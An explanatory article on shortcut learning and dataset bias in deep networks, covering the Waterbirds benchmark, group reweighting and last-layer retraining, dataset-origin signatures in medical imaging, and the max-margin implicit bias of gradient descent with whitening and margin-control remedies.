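# Shortcut learning and dataset bias in deep networks, and whether reweighting data can prevent reliance on shortcuts

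## What shortcut learning is and what the reweighting claim says

Shortcut learning is a failure of machine-learning models, especially deep neural networks, in which a model reaches the right answers by a rule that stops working when conditions change. An image classifier, for example, is a network that assigns a label such as "cow" to a photograph. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples. If an irrelevant property of the examples is correlated with the label, a rule based on that property will match the labels too. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network that has in effect learned to detect grass labels most of them correctly but fails on a cow on a beach. The skew in the data that makes this possible is called dataset bias.

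One family of remedies changes how much each training example counts, so that the irrelevant property no longer predicts the label. This usually meant training the whole network on the reweighted examples. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued that the network has learned to recognise the cow anyway, so refitting only its last layer on balanced data is enough and takes far less computation.

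### Shortcuts, features and groups

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder test conditions. In their account, only some of the rules that fit the training examples also work on new examples from the same source. An ordinary test set contains such examples, since it usually comes from a random split of one collection. Shortcuts therefore pass it, along with the few rules that also work when the data change systematically.

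Their toy experiment illustrates this with stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on these pictures did very well on new ones with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the shapes moved elsewhere, because it had learned to use location. It could also have classified the training pictures by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures identifies one of these rules as the right one, so that judgement has to come from people.

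A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the true labelling, such as location in the toy pictures or grass behind a cow. A core feature is a property that the true label depends on. A shortcut is a rule that relies on a spurious feature.

### Waterbirds

Most of the experiments on the 2022 claim use Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to study this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They pasted birds cut from an existing collection of bird photographs onto scenes from another collection. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds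 on land backgrounds.

Each combination of a label and a value of the spurious feature makes a group, so Waterbirds has four.

| Group | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

The correlation holds for the majority groups, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, but not for the minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds in the validation and test sets, which removes the correlation there, though landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

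Papers assign these counts to groups in two incompatible ways. Kirichenko and colleagues give the same four training sizes but attach 3,498 to waterbirds on water and 56 to landbirds on water, and the table in Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, has the same swap. Those labels are wrong, because the paper that introduced the dataset gives waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 of the 4,795 training images. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list all four sizes under the right names.

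A classifier that labels a bird a waterbird if there is water behind it, and a landbird otherwise, gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) right but every image in the minority groups wrong. Because average accuracy barely reflects this failure, researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network (a ResNet-50) on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, it classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, and waterbirds on land have a share of 1.2%, so misclassifying two in five of them lowers the average by about half a percentage point.

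The background is the spurious feature here only because the task is to name the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, training networks to name the background with the bird as the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with the usual 95% correlation, against 93.2% for a network trained on balanced data. Networks can evidently come to rely on a spurious feature without a general bias toward backgrounds.

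### The last layer

A classification network falls into two pieces. The lower and much larger piece, the encoder, turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, the representation. The last layer only weighs these numbers and adds them up. For a task with two classes the score is

$$s = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_d z_d + b,$$

and the network answers "waterbird" if $s$ is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. Fitting the last layer while the encoder stays frozen therefore amounts to logistic regression, an old and cheap statistical method.

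Researchers use the same method to find out what information a representation holds. They fit a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the frozen representation. If the probe can predict the kind of bird from $z$, including on the minority groups, then $z$ holds that information in a form that a last layer could use, though the network's own last layer may make little use of it.

A deliberately oversimplified example shows how changing only the last layer can correct errors caused by a shortcut. Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for the bird ($+1$ for a waterbird, $-1$ for a landbird) and one for the background ($+1$ for water, $-1$ for land), and the last layer gives them weights 1 and 2. A waterbird on land scores $1 - 2 = -1$, so the network classifies it as a landbird. It makes the opposite mistake on landbirds over water and gets both majority groups right. If the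 background's weight is lowered from 2 to 0.2, the waterbird on land scores $+0.8$, and all four groups are classified correctly with no change to the encoder. Real representations are messier, but Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar on Waterbirds, where the network's score for a whole picture was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

### The average loss and the weighted loss

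Training needs a loss $\ell$, a number that is small when the network's answer fits the label and large when it is confidently wrong. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over all $N$ training examples as small as possible. Writing $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the network's output on example $i$ and $y_i$ for its label,

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\, L_g(\theta),$$

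where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$ and $L_g$ the average loss within that group. The second form shows the difficulty: each group's loss counts in proportion to its size.

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight $w_g$ that depends on its group:

$$L_{w}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{g(i)}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g w_g}{N}\, L_g(\theta).$$

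With four groups, the choice $w_g = N/(4n_g)$ makes every coefficient in the last sum equal to one quarter, so each group contributes equally regardless of its size. For Waterbirds, $N$ is 4,795, and the weights are about 0.34 for landbirds on land, 6.5 for landbirds on water, 21.4 for waterbirds on land and 1.13 for waterbirds on water. One waterbird on land therefore counts as much as about 62 landbirds on land. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use weights of $N/n_g$, which are four times as large but don't change the best $\theta$. Both choices require knowing the group of each training example, but not the groups of the examples the network is later used on.

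Under these weights, the background rule's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%, which is chance, because the two groups it gets right now carry half the total weight. A rule based on the bird itself stays as accurate as before. This difference is the case for reweighting. Balancing only the two classes is a weaker measure because, even when landbirds and waterbirds have equal weight, the background still predicts the label 95% of the time within each class.

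Upsampling and subsampling also give the groups equal weight. Upsampling leaves the loss alone and changes how often each example appears, by picking a group at random and then an image from that group. Over 4,795 draws, each waterbird on land appears about 21 times, while somewhat fewer than a third of the landbirds on land appear at all. In expectation, this is equivalent to weighting the loss, as Hill and colleagues note for class-balancing, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues call it reweighting. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups once, before training starts, until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds that leaves 56 images in each group, or 224 altogether, which is under 5% of the training set. This balances the groups as upsampling does, but the network can't learn anything from the more than 4,500 discarded images.

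### The claim

The argument of Kirichenko and colleagues has three parts, and they can fail separately.

1. Networks that come out of ordinary training have learned the core features well enough, even when they seem to rely heavily on spurious ones.
2. The fault therefore lies in the last layer. The problem is "not in the features extracted by the models", they write, but in the weights that those features receive.
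3. Refitting that layer on a small set of data in which all groups are equally common is enough to match or beat the best existing methods.

This procedure is called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It reweights the features, which are the entries of $z$, rather than the examples. To balance the examples, it uses subsampling, normally on held-out data that the encoder has not trained on. Last-layer retraining is the broader term for any method that refits the last layer on held-out data, whether or not the data is balanced.

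The title uses "sufficient" without qualification, but in the text the core features are only "often" learned. On their synthetic test images, a probe could recover the core feature with high accuracy if the correlation in the training data was below 100%, or if the core feature was not too much harder to learn than the spurious one. The case that met neither condition had a perfect correlation between an easy cue, a handwritten 0 or 1, and a hard core feature, a small photograph of a car or a truck. They also acknowledge that better training could improve the representations.

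The third part requires more than the first. A representation might contain the core feature, but in a form that no weighting of its entries can separate from the cue. Refitting would then work poorly even though the network has learned about the bird. Refitting also requires data that many practitioners lack, because someone has to label the groups and find enough minority examples.

### What would count as success

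"Preventing reliance on a shortcut" can mean keeping the cue out of the representation, leaving it there but keeping the decision from using it, or just raising worst-group accuracy. In the two-number example, cutting the background's weight to 0.2 brought worst-group accuracy to 100%. But the background is still in the representation, and swapping land for water still changes the score by 0.4. That might be enough to change the answer for a bird that the encoder could barely identify.

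Last-layer retraining cannot achieve the first aim because it leaves the encoder unchanged. Finding out whether it achieves the second requires a separate test, in which we change the cue and check whether the output changes. Another line of work acts on the decision directly. For example, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) proposes editing each input text to carry every value of the cue in turn, such as each gender, and combining the model's predictions with fixed weights. The model itself stays biased, but it is run on the same set of cue values for every text.

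Higher accuracy also doesn't always mean less reliance on the cue. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures a model's reliance on the cue separately from its test loss and proves a trade-off between the two. Using the cue can help on data like the training data, because a water background is evidence for a waterbird as long as the correlation lasts. A shortfall in the worst group need not come from the cue either, since some birds are hard to classify on any background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained and tested a network on Waterbirds birds against plain grey, with no background to exploit, and its worst-group accuracy was 95.5%.

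The gap between the second and third aims has already appeared in practice. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. Accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions without a patch, rose from 64% to 86%. But some of the entries of the representation that the new last layer kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The evidence is a set of heat maps from one dataset, and Le and colleagues doubt how accurate such maps are. It therefore does not refute the claim, but it is a good reason to check which of the three aims was measured in any reported success.

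## How shortcuts get into datasets, and failures they have caused

Sagawa and colleagues deliberately built the correlation into Waterbirds. In most datasets, it arises unintentionally from how people choose, label and record the examples, or from a real-world correlation between the cue and the label.

### Routes by which a cue comes to predict a label

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, named four likely sources of bias in collections of photographs.

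- **Selection:** a collection may favour street scenes, say, or whatever an internet search returns for a keyword.
- **Capture:** photographers tend to picture an object in similar ways. Cars in one dataset mostly appeared from the side.
- **Labelling:** annotators draw the lines between categories differently, so one writes "grass" where another writes "lawn".
- **The negative set:** a car detector learns partly from pictures without cars. If those are all of one sort, anything they happen to lack can pass for a sign of a car.

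In "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011), Torralba and Efros tested whether datasets contain too narrow a range of negative examples, meaning images without the target object. They trained detectors on each of six datasets, then tested them with negative examples drawn from all six. Performance fell by about 20% on three of the datasets.

Annotators can also write the cue into the data. In natural language inference, the task is to classify whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences for the standard datasets. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) found that workers asked to write a contradiction often used a negative word such as "nobody". On one dataset, a simple classifier given only the second sentence was right about 67% of the time, twice the rate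 of guessing, even though the correct label depends on both sentences.

Cameras and image compression leave cues in photographs that people can't see. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that a photograph's camera model and JPEG compression affect which other images an encoder treats as similar to it. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) traced this to the training data in *Invisible Shortcuts*. In a large web collection, for example, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, JPEG settings are associated with the object classes, though only weakly (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1).

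To see what a stronger association would do, they recompressed every ImageNet picture with one of 22 JPEG settings. They assigned each class a setting and applied it to that class's pictures with a chosen probability, using a random setting otherwise. As that probability rose, networks trained on the pictures became worse at recognising objects in the original test images and better at recognising them in test images compressed by the same scheme. When the settings were random, a linear probe could barely identify them from the network's representation. The pictures contained compression traces either way, so the network encoded the traces because they correlated with class.

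In a second experiment, which bears directly on reweighting, Stojnić and colleagues trained encoders on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs. The link between camera settings and subject was stronger than usual in one set, natural in another, and weaker in the third. They weakened the link by subsampling the subjects that were too common for each combination of settings. The encoders trained on the set with the weakest link recognised content best, and camera traces tended to interfere with their recognition least. Probes for the camera settings gave less clear results, so the traces may well have stayed in the representation.

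Pooling data from several places can also introduce shortcuts. If a disease is common at one hospital and rare at another, anything in the image that reveals the hospital predicts the disease. Other correlations are real, such as ducks living near water, and more careful data collection would not remove them.

### Telling datasets apart

In a test called "Name That Dataset", Torralba and Efros checked whether a classifier could tell which dataset an image came from, as it should if the collection process leaves traces in the images. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets, using simple image descriptors common before deep learning. It identified the right dataset for 39% of new images, against 8% for guessing. The datasets' different purposes explain part of this result, but the classifier also reached 61% on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, where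 guessing gives 20%. The differences between datasets also affected recognition. For finding images that contain a car, average precision was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with much larger and supposedly more varied collections. Their main test used a million training images each from YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC and DataComp (both from the wider web). A modern network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He split one dataset at random into three. Networks could memorise which part each training image belonged to if there weren't too many images, but they did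 no better than guessing on new ones. The real datasets must therefore differ in ways that carry over to new images.

Researchers still disagree about what that difference consists of. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and shrank them, and accuracy stayed well above chance, so they concluded that the network used more than low-level traces. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed different kinds of information from the same three collections and trained a new classifier each time.

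| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original image | 82.0% |
| Only fine detail (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| A machine-written paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Only the average colour | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that most of the signal comes from image size. The collections differ in their typical resolution, and resizing every picture to the same size leaves traces of the original resolution. They tested networks trained on the three collections with 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, each 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. Each network assigned between 746 and 831 of the textures to DataComp. They then grouped real photographs by similarity in a pretrained encoder's representation,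 without using the dataset labels, and the groups matched the datasets for only 47% of images. They conclude from this that the collections differ little in content.

The texture experiment is convincing about resolution, but the 47% probably understates the differences in content, because clustering finds only the main ways images vary. In another of their tests, clustering completely failed to separate original pictures from copies enlarged by a super-resolution model, although a linear probe on the same representation was 76.6% accurate. Clustering could miss a modest difference in subject matter just as easily. A classifier given only descriptions of the images was still 66.1% accurate, so the collections seem to differ both in what they show and in how the files were made.

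Medical collections are even easier to tell apart. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, sampled 100,000 chest X-rays from each of four public datasets and converted them to the same format and size. A standard network identified the source with an F1 score (an average that balances misses against false alarms) of about 99%, even when the images showed only the lungs and heart. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found strong site signatures in the same four datasets.

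These experiments don't show that a network trained for another purpose uses an image's source. It would do so only if the source also predicted the label, and here the source *is* the label. However, Liu and He also fitted a linear probe on an encoder that had been trained on ImageNet without labels and had seen none of the three collections. The probe identified the source of 76.2% of images, so in last-layer retraining, the new layer can have access to the source even if the encoder was not trained to recognise datasets.

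### Documented failures

The best-known failures date from 2018 to 2020. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and an Indiana network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the images from the other two sources. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

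| Model | Mount Sinai and NIH together | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |
| Trained on Mount Sinai | – | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Trained on NIH | – | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |

Much of the pooled model's apparent gain, to 0.931, came from telling the hospitals apart. Within each hospital, it scored hardly differently from the hospital's own model. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-ray, scores 0.861 on the combined test, and a separate network recognised the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The pooled model did no worse at Indiana than the other two models, so the table shows only that its test score was misleading, not that pooling damaged it. The Indiana scores are also imprecise because the hospital had just 39 pneumonia cases.

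Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly pneumonia was correlated with hospital. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how many of the cases came from each. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, performance rose on the combined test but not at Indiana. When the rates were equal, as they would be after balancing the groups, performance did not differ significantly between the combined test and Indiana, though Indiana had so few cases that the comparison could have missed a modest gap.

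In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested an approved melanoma classifier, already on the market, on 130 skin lesions photographed with and without the ink that surgeons use to mark suspicious spots. The classifier correctly identified 84.1% of the benign lesions as benign without ink, but only 45.8% with ink. Cropping the ink out of the pictures removed the problem. Because the lesions were the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the ink, which a test at a new hospital can't do.

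McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, ran a similar test on language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models answered "follows" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first, which is usually correct in the training data. So they wrote pairs for which this rule gives the wrong answer, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The models they tested, including BERT (a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards), did well on the ordinary test set, but on most kinds of the new pairs they were right far less than half the time.

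ImageNet classifiers depend on texture and background. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 22% of a standard network's matched the shape, compared with about 96% of people's. In a worst-case test, *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) tried many backgrounds for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network answer wrongly.

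*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to attribute a failure to a shortcut. The researchers trained a research model on breast-screening exams from Newfoundland and Labrador. Only 149 of the 5,997 exams were suspicious, so they added abnormal cases from two other datasets, one Chinese and one of digitised film. AUC on the Newfoundland test exams fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. They kept the encoder frozen and trained only a small classifier on top, with a fixed share of abnormal cases in every batch. This balanced the classes, but no weights could have balanced the groups formed by class and source dataset, because every normal exam came from Newfoundland.

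Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues suggest that the model drifted towards detecting the source of an image, which can be identified almost perfectly from the same frozen encoder's features. However, when they ran tests in which some of the abnormal cases came from the added datasets, the model's AUC was only about 0.65. A model that relied on the source should have done very well on these tests, because the source would mark those cases as abnormal. The added cases also had more obvious cancers than a screening programme usually sees, and this medical difference might also explain the drop in performance. The study therefore provides good evidence that pooling did harm, but much weaker evidence that a shortcut was the reason.

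### When a cue counts as spurious

In several of these cases, the cue was real evidence. Suppose a bird's appearance alone makes it four times as likely to be a landbird as a waterbird, and that both kinds are equally common. In the Waterbirds training set, a water background is 19 times as common behind waterbirds as behind landbirds (95% against 5%). If appearance and background are otherwise unrelated, the odds multiply:

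$$\frac{P(\text{waterbird} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{landbird} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{1}{4} \times 19 = 4.75.$$

"Waterbird" is then the better answer, with a probability of about 83%. Where each kind of bird is equally likely to be on either background, the factor of 19 becomes 1 and the probability falls to 20%, so "waterbird" is no longer the better answer for the same photograph. Torralba and Efros similarly argued that it makes little sense to call a whole dataset free of bias without saying who is looking and for what task.

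One test is therefore whether the correlation will hold where people use the model. Habitat may stay predictive for a fixed camera beside a lake but not for an app that people take anywhere. But the hospital cue could stay accurate for years and still not help a doctor at Mount Sinai rank patients, because all the patients there share it.

Even a stable cue is illegitimate if relying on it defeats the classifier's purpose. Surgical ink is a fairly reliable sign that a doctor was worried about a lesion, and it might remain one. But a doctor who consults a classifier wants a second opinion, and a classifier that relies on the ink only repeats the earlier doctor's suspicion. Using worst-group accuracy also involves a judgement about purpose, namely that a waterbird in a forest matters no less than one on a lake, however rare it is. Someone who cares only about the total number of errors may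 reasonably disagree.

A cue can also be necessary for a task, as the background was when Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task. Stojnić and colleagues note that sensitivity to camera and compression traces partly explains why some encoders are good at spotting AI-generated images. Anyone who reweights data by group has to first decide which cue to discount, because the groups depend on that choice.

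## Why training settles on the shortcut

Some networks use a cue because it carries evidence about the label, but networks also rely on shortcuts when the core feature already determines the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds, so the background adds no information once the body is known. A network could bring the training loss to zero using the body alone, yet ordinary training still produces networks that depend on the background.

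They reproduced the effect in a task small enough to analyse. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and an input of 300 numbers:

$$x = (B a,\; y,\; \delta_1, \dots, \delta_{298}).$$

The second number is the label, so it is a perfect core feature. The cue $a$ is also $+1$ or $-1$. It equals the label in 90% of the training examples, and the factor $B = 10$ makes it large. The other 298 numbers are random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 of these examples classified all of them correctly, with a final loss of around $10^{-9}$. On test data where the cue matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, and it was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. It scored about 90% on the test examples whose cue matched the label and about 30% on the rest. A classifier that used only the second number would have scored 100% on both groups.

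### From gradient descent to the largest margin

Many classifiers can get every training example right, so we need to know which one training produces. A linear classifier gives each input $x$ the score $w^\top x$. The margin of example $i$ is $m_i = y_i w^\top x_i$, which is positive when the classifier gets the example right. The data are linearly separable if some $w$ makes every margin positive. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that when each input has more entries than there are examples, infinitely many directions of $w$ can separate the data, but only some of them work well on new data.

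Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction gradient descent takes. The argument is easiest to follow for the loss $e^{-m}$, which is close to the usual logistic loss when the margin $m$ is large.

1. On separable data, no finite $w$ minimises the loss, because scaling up a separating $w$ increases every margin. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction affects the answers.
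2. Each example pulls $w$ towards $y_i x_i$ with strength $e^{-m_i}$. If two examples have margins of 10 and 12, the first pulls about 7 times as hard. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 20 and 24, and the first pulls about 55 times as hard.
3. Eventually almost all the pull comes from the examples with the smallest margins, so $w$ points in a direction that combines these examples alone, with non-negative coefficients.
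4. Such a combination, suitably scaled, satisfies the optimality conditions for

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i w^\top x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The solution is the max-margin classifier.

The loss contains no term for the norm, so the preference for a small norm comes from gradient descent. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) notes that this preference holds for any starting point and any small enough step size. Soudry and colleagues warned that other optimisers, such as the widely used Adam, change the bias, but Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam also tends towards a max-margin solution. Weighting the examples' losses doesn't change the eventual solution either. But convergence to the max-margin direction is very slow. After $t$ steps, the loss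 has fallen roughly like $1/t$, while the distance from that direction has fallen only like $1/\log t$.

### Why a large feature is cheap

In the 300-number task, a classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 to reach a margin of 1, so its squared norm is 1. The cue is ten times as large, so a classifier that uses only the cue can give the majority examples the same margin with a weight of 1/10 and a squared norm of 0.01, but it gives the minority examples a margin of $-1$.

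The model can use the noise to correct its errors on minority examples. If there is only one such example, its 298 noise values have a squared length of about 298. Their dot product with another example's noise averages zero and is typically about 17 in size. Multiplying the example's noise vector by its label and by $2/298$, then adding the result to the weights, therefore raises its own margin by 2 and changes the others by only about 0.1. This adds $4/298$, or about 0.013, to the squared norm. Even if the cue's weight is raised slightly to offset the changes to the other margins, the total squared norm is a few hundredths, compared with 1 for the core feature.

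The saving shrinks as the number of minority examples grows, because each needs its own correction and the corrections interfere with one another. Puli and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the cue still outweighs the core feature in the max-margin classifier if minority examples make up at most a tenth of the data, there are enough noise dimensions for the number of minority examples, and $B$ is large enough. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than there are training examples.

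This explains how a classifier can classify its training data perfectly but do poorly on new minority examples, whose noise is different. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds showed the same pattern.

The argument depends on noise. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider a dataset with only a core feature and a cue, where all the examples in a group sit at the same point. The max-margin classifier then ignores the cue. In richer data, they attribute reliance on the cue to what they call geometric skew, meaning that fitting a few minority examples takes a smaller norm than fitting the whole training set by its core features. A classifier can therefore keep its norm smaller by using the cue for the majority and fitting the exceptions separately. They tested max-margin classifiers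 on handwritten digits, with 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other, and added a number representing background colour. The digits' own features were enough to separate the classes, but as the correlation between colour and class rose in training, accuracy fell steadily on test data where the correlation was reversed.

### Whitening as a test of the explanation

Nobody multiplies the background of a real photograph by ten. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, put the argument in terms of variance, which one can measure in any network's representation. Let $z$ be the representation, shifted so that its average is zero. Its covariance matrix gives perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_r$ along which the data are uncorrelated, with variance $\lambda_k$ along $u_k$. Now define

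$$\tilde z_k = \frac{u_k^\top z}{\sqrt{\lambda_k}}, \qquad v_k = \sqrt{\lambda_k}\; u_k^\top w.$$

The first formula rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1, a step called whitening. The second rescales the weights to compensate, so the score stays the same: $w^\top z = \sum_k v_k \tilde z_k$. Each $v_k$ is the change in the score when the input moves one standard deviation along direction $k$. Any part of $w$ outside these directions would add to the norm without affecting a training score, so the smallest-norm classifier has no such part, and

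$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k (u_k^\top w)^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

The same influence on the score therefore adds 100 times less to $\|w\|^2$ along a direction with variance 100 than along one with variance 1. The argument also applies to probes that don't reach the max-margin limit, because people usually fit them with an explicit penalty on $\|w\|^2$, which can be written as the same sum.

After whitening, the squared weight norm is $\sum_k v_k^2$, so high-variance directions no longer need smaller weights to produce the same change in output. If training favors shortcuts because they lie along such directions, whitening should reduce reliance on them. This is a clean test because whitening is a reversible change of coordinates, which changes the classifiers' norms but not which classifiers are available.

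Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which the label is whether the hair is blond and the cue is gender. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, a language inference dataset in which the cue is a negation word in the second sentence. They then froze each encoder and fitted linear probes to its training representations, both with and without whitening. The probes used no group labels. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points. It also significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but did not significantly change it on MultiNLI. Two newer encoders, DINO for images and DeBERTa for text, gave similar results.

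The explanation predicts a gain from whitening only where the cue lies along high-variance directions. Whitening moved the probe away from such directions on all three datasets. It therefore reduced the bias on MultiNLI too, but worst-group accuracy there barely changed. A background fills much of a photograph and plausibly accounts for much of the variance, whereas a negation is a single word. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that a classifier may need them for the task anyway. The max-margin bias is thus a good candidate for the cause of the errors on Waterbirds, but those on MultiNLI must have another cause.

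Even on Waterbirds, the explanation doesn't fit every result. Holstege and colleagues also tried standardisation, which gives each entry of the representation a variance of 1 but leaves the correlations between entries. Whitening beat it by 23.6 points, so standardisation must have done about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. Yet standardisation also moved the probe towards lower-variance directions, though less than whitening did. Relying less on high-variance directions evidently doesn't guarantee better accuracy on the worst group.

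Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, even though DFR fits the last layer on balanced groups. The smallest group in the held-out data had only 13 images, so each fit used very few images. AFR, which refits the last layer with more weight on examples that are hard for the network, also improved on Waterbirds. On the other datasets, whitening made no significant difference to DFR or AFR. On MultiNLI, it reduced performance by 0.8 points for NeuronTune, which discards entries of the representation that have high values on misclassified examples.

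When there are about as many noise dimensions as examples, some directions hardly vary in the training data, and whitening magnifies them until the classifier can use them to memorise. This happens in synthetic data much like the 300-number task, so Holstege and colleagues used an adjusted estimate of the variances. They proved that when there are more noise dimensions than examples, the whitened classifier's reliance on the cue no longer grows with the cue's scale. For the values in their simulation, the cue's effect on the score is about 2% of the core feature's, according to the formula.

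### Controlling the margins

Puli and colleagues changed the loss instead. A perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, while a cue gives the majority larger margins than the minority. They proved that in their task, with more training examples than input dimensions, any classifier with equal margins on all training examples uses the core feature alone. They then designed losses, called margin control, that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough. One adds a multiple of the squared score to the usual loss. Whitening works in a similar way, because the whitened max-margin problem amounts to minimising the sum of the squared margins while keeping each at 1 or more.

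They compared four such losses with ordinary training on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of online comments labeled for toxicity, and its cue is a mention of a demographic group. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the researchers used group labels to choose the settings.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Margin control (range over four losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
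| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

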